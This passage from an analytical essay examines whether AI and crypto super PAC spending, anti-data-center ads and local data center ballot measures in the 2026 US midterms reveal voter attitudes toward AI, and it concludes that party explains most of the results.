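| South Carolina Senate | Republican | AI $4.1 | Democrat |
| Wisconsin 1st District | Republican | Crypto $1.9 | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Republican | AI $1.0, crypto $0.8 | Democrat |
| Texas Senate | Republican | Crypto $1.4 | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd District | Republican | AI safety $1.0, crypto $0.2 | Democrat |
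| Iowa Senate | Republican | Crypto $0.7, AI $0.2 | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Republican | AI $0.8 | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | Republican | AI $0.1 | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st District | Split | AI $0.5 for the Republican, AI safety $0.6 against her | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Republican | Crypto $13.9, AI safety $0.3 | Republican |
| Colorado 8th District | Democrat | AI safety $1.6 | Democrat |

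Party accounts for nearly all of these results. All nine losing candidates were Republicans, and Democrats won all 11 races outside Nebraska, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Once we know the candidates' parties, the industry's support for a candidate doesn't help predict who won.

Republicans did badly far beyond these contests. NBC projected that Democrats would win at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993, and Democrats took seven Senate seats from Republicans (Friedman, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, 2026). The crypto groups had spent $125.5 million supporting Republicans and $45 million supporting Democrats (White, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, 2026). Because about three-quarters of that money backed Republicans, the groups were likely to do badly whenever Republicans did.

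Most of this money also had little to do with AI. Crypto groups' spending in Ohio alone made up more than 85% of the $74.7 million that went to losing sides. White's figures add up to only about $7 million in spending by AI groups on the nine losers. Almost $1 million of that came from Public First, which wants stronger regulation and had backed the Republican in Alabama during his primary.

Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future lost. If voters had been punishing opponents of regulation, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. The tally suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's AI backers, though a handful of close races can't rule out a difference of a few points.

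Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his Senate seat in 2024, and Fairshake, the largest crypto super PAC, took credit. In 2026 crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him from returning, but he won. These results don't show that crypto money decided the first election or that resentment of it decided the second, because Brown had a different opponent in 2026 and the national mood had shifted toward his party.

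### How the groups explained the results

Each side could count the races in a way that favored it. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it spent in, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. When she published these figures ten days after the election, the crypto groups had also lost Michigan's 4th District, which had been too close to call.

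Fairshake's count includes primaries, where crypto money did better. Industry groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million (64%) went to winners. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so a national swing toward the Democrats can't explain those results. They fit the idea that November's losses had more to do with party than with hostility toward the industry. But the results are for crypto, not AI, and the groups may have picked candidates who were going to win anyway.

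Stan reports that Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The Democrat it favored in Colorado defeated a Republican incumbent, but many other Democrats beat Republican incumbents without its help. The claim also leaves out the Republicans it supported who lost.

After the New York primary, Leading the Future said only that it would keep backing candidates who supported national AI rules "with strong and smart guardrails". In October, before the general election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

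Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these super PACs spend partly to send other politicians a message. A legislator who sees $8 million in ads against Bores may decide not to pursue AI regulation, even if the ads changed few votes. If so, the spending could affect AI policy without being evidence of what voters want.

### Thirteen boosters out of fifteen

Lawmakers' records are a better measure of their position on AI than their donors are. Newsweek rated every sitting member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), based on their votes and public statements. Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters, and concluded that the strongest supporters of AI had been the most likely to lose.

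That doesn't follow, because Newsweek didn't report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. Suppose 60 House Republicans faced close races and 52 of them were boosters. If 13 of the 52 boosters and 2 of the 8 others lost, both groups lost 25% of their races, and a pro-AI record would have made no difference. But if only 30 of the 60 were boosters, the same losses would mean that 43% of boosters lost, compared with 7% of the others. In both cases, 13 of the 15 Republicans who lost were boosters, which gives the same headline figure of 87%.

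Republican AI boosters have to be compared with other Republicans in similarly close districts. Boosters in districts that Republicans always win by 30 points were never in danger of losing, so including them would hide any penalty. Researchers would also need to account for loyalty to President Trump, who promoted AI and data centers. Republicans who supported his AI policy may have supported him on everything else, and voters could have punished them for that.

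The count of 15 was also early and probably incomplete. Republicans held the House before the election, so Democrats had at most 217 seats and needed to gain at least 41 to reach 258. Some of those gains, however, were in seats with no incumbent running.

The pattern was weaker among senators. Two of the five defeated Republicans (40%) had booster scores, although Newsweek reports 60%. Five people are too few for either figure to mean much.

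The scorecard is least informative about catastrophe. It covered safety, jobs, regulation, national security and data centers, and the two parties' average scores were close on all of these except data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Knowing a candidate's party would therefore have helped voters a lot in predicting the candidate's record on data centers, but little on AI safety.

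### Did the data center ads work?

Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns generally ran hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of TV ads featuring data centers. The best-known target was Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". By Stan's count, Leading the Future's affiliates had spent $4.8 million supporting her, more than on any other competitive general election race, and she lost.

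Those ads attacked Graham for promoting the president's data center instead of lowering living costs. In Ohio, Brown accused his opponent of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Both attacks were about who pays and who profits, so a voter could find them persuasive without worrying about what AI might do.

Several writers credit the backlash against data centers with helping the Democrats. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centers helped shape key races, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) makes the claim in its title. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district. But Democrats also took Senate seats in Kansas and South Carolina, and a party doing that well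 would win many surprising districts, including some with a data center dispute, even if nobody voted because of data centers.

No published comparison appears to support the opposite claim, that Democrats who advertised on data centers did worse than those who didn't, and that claim would be just as hard to establish. Campaigns buy ads where they expect a close race. Suppose Democrats ran data center ads in districts where they would otherwise have won 48% of the vote, but not in districts where they would have won 56%. If the ads added one point, the candidates who ran them would average 49%, seven points below the others, and the ads would look harmful even though they helped.

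Comparing each candidate's result with the party's previous result in the same district would remove much of this problem. But campaigns probably ran these ads where people were already angry about data centers, so an unusually large swing to the Democrats there might come from that anger rather than the ads.

A better test would compare neighboring counties that get their television from different cities. If voters on one side of the boundary saw many more of the ads, and the two sides had voted alike before, a difference in November would be decent evidence that the ads had an effect. Campaigns could get stronger evidence by choosing at random where to run the ads. Either test could show that fear of catastrophe changed votes only if some of the ads were about catastrophe.

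### Forty of forty-one local votes

Local ballot measures let people vote directly on data center development, without candidates or party labels. Mills reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local contests on November 3. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted development or expressed opposition to it, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

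In *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, published by the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) count 265,967 votes on local measures, with 77% in favor of restrictions. They use a longer list of 47 measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and say 44 passed.

Opposition crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, the Stanford law professor, said Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that passed restrictions. This is likely in any evenly divided town where 77% of voters backed a restriction, because even if every Democrat backed it, 54% of Republicans must have backed it too.

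Refusing a data center can mean giving up construction work, permanent jobs and tax revenue. Trump had warned in August that communities that turned data centers away would end up "backwards and poor". Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, also thought that some parts of the country needed the development and that a national ban would be a mistake. Voters in these 40 places heard some version of that argument and mostly weren't persuaded. They accepted a greater risk of loss than people do when they answer a survey question about giving up growth for safety.

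They may not have felt they were giving up much, though. In focus groups held by Brent Buchanan, the Republican pollster, explaining that data centers support services such as GPS and Netflix did little to change some participants' minds. They replied that those services already worked and asked why more data centers were needed. A town that rejects a data center also keeps its access to AI, because the company can build somewhere else. A pause would be a larger sacrifice, since everyone would have to do without more powerful systems and any medical or economic benefits they might have brought.

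Some of the measures only expressed an opinion, so voters gave up nothing directly by passing them. The 41 contests also weren't a random sample of American towns, because the issue is more likely to reach the ballot where a developer has proposed a project and neighbors have organized against it. Fewer than three in a thousand midterm voters took part in one, assuming that at least 100 million Americans voted. But national polls also find broad opposition to local data centers, so the results probably aren't unique to these towns.

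People commonly complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. In a Gallup survey cited by Slade and colleagues, 70% of Americans opposed data centers in their area, and 72% raised environmental or quality-of-life concerns. These harms affect people where they live, and a local vote can prevent them.

Persily saw a wider anxiety about AI behind these votes, which he attributed to distrust of large technology companies and to AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks. He didn't dismiss the complaints about bills and water as excuses. His view is plausible, but the vote totals can't confirm it because they don't distinguish voters worried about their jobs from voters worried about their wells.

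The AI Policy Institute's June poll is slight evidence that he is right. Support for banning local data centers fell by about a third when the alternative included guardrails on AI, which suggests that many people who wanted a ban were reacting at least partly to AI itself. They could have been thinking of jobs, surveillance, children or catastrophe.

Opponents of development lost only in Harwood, where the proposed review would have covered other developments as well as data centers. Voters there might have accepted a rule aimed only at data centers, which would fit the idea that people object to AI in particular. But they may just as well have disliked adding requirements for every builder in town, and one small community's vote isn't enough evidence to tell.

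A person who fears that AI will cause human extinction also has little reason to oppose a single data center, since moving it to another county would not reduce the danger. Some might vote against it anyway, to slow the industry or send a message. Others might focus on national politics instead, where very few candidates on the ballot in November disagreed about catastrophic risk.
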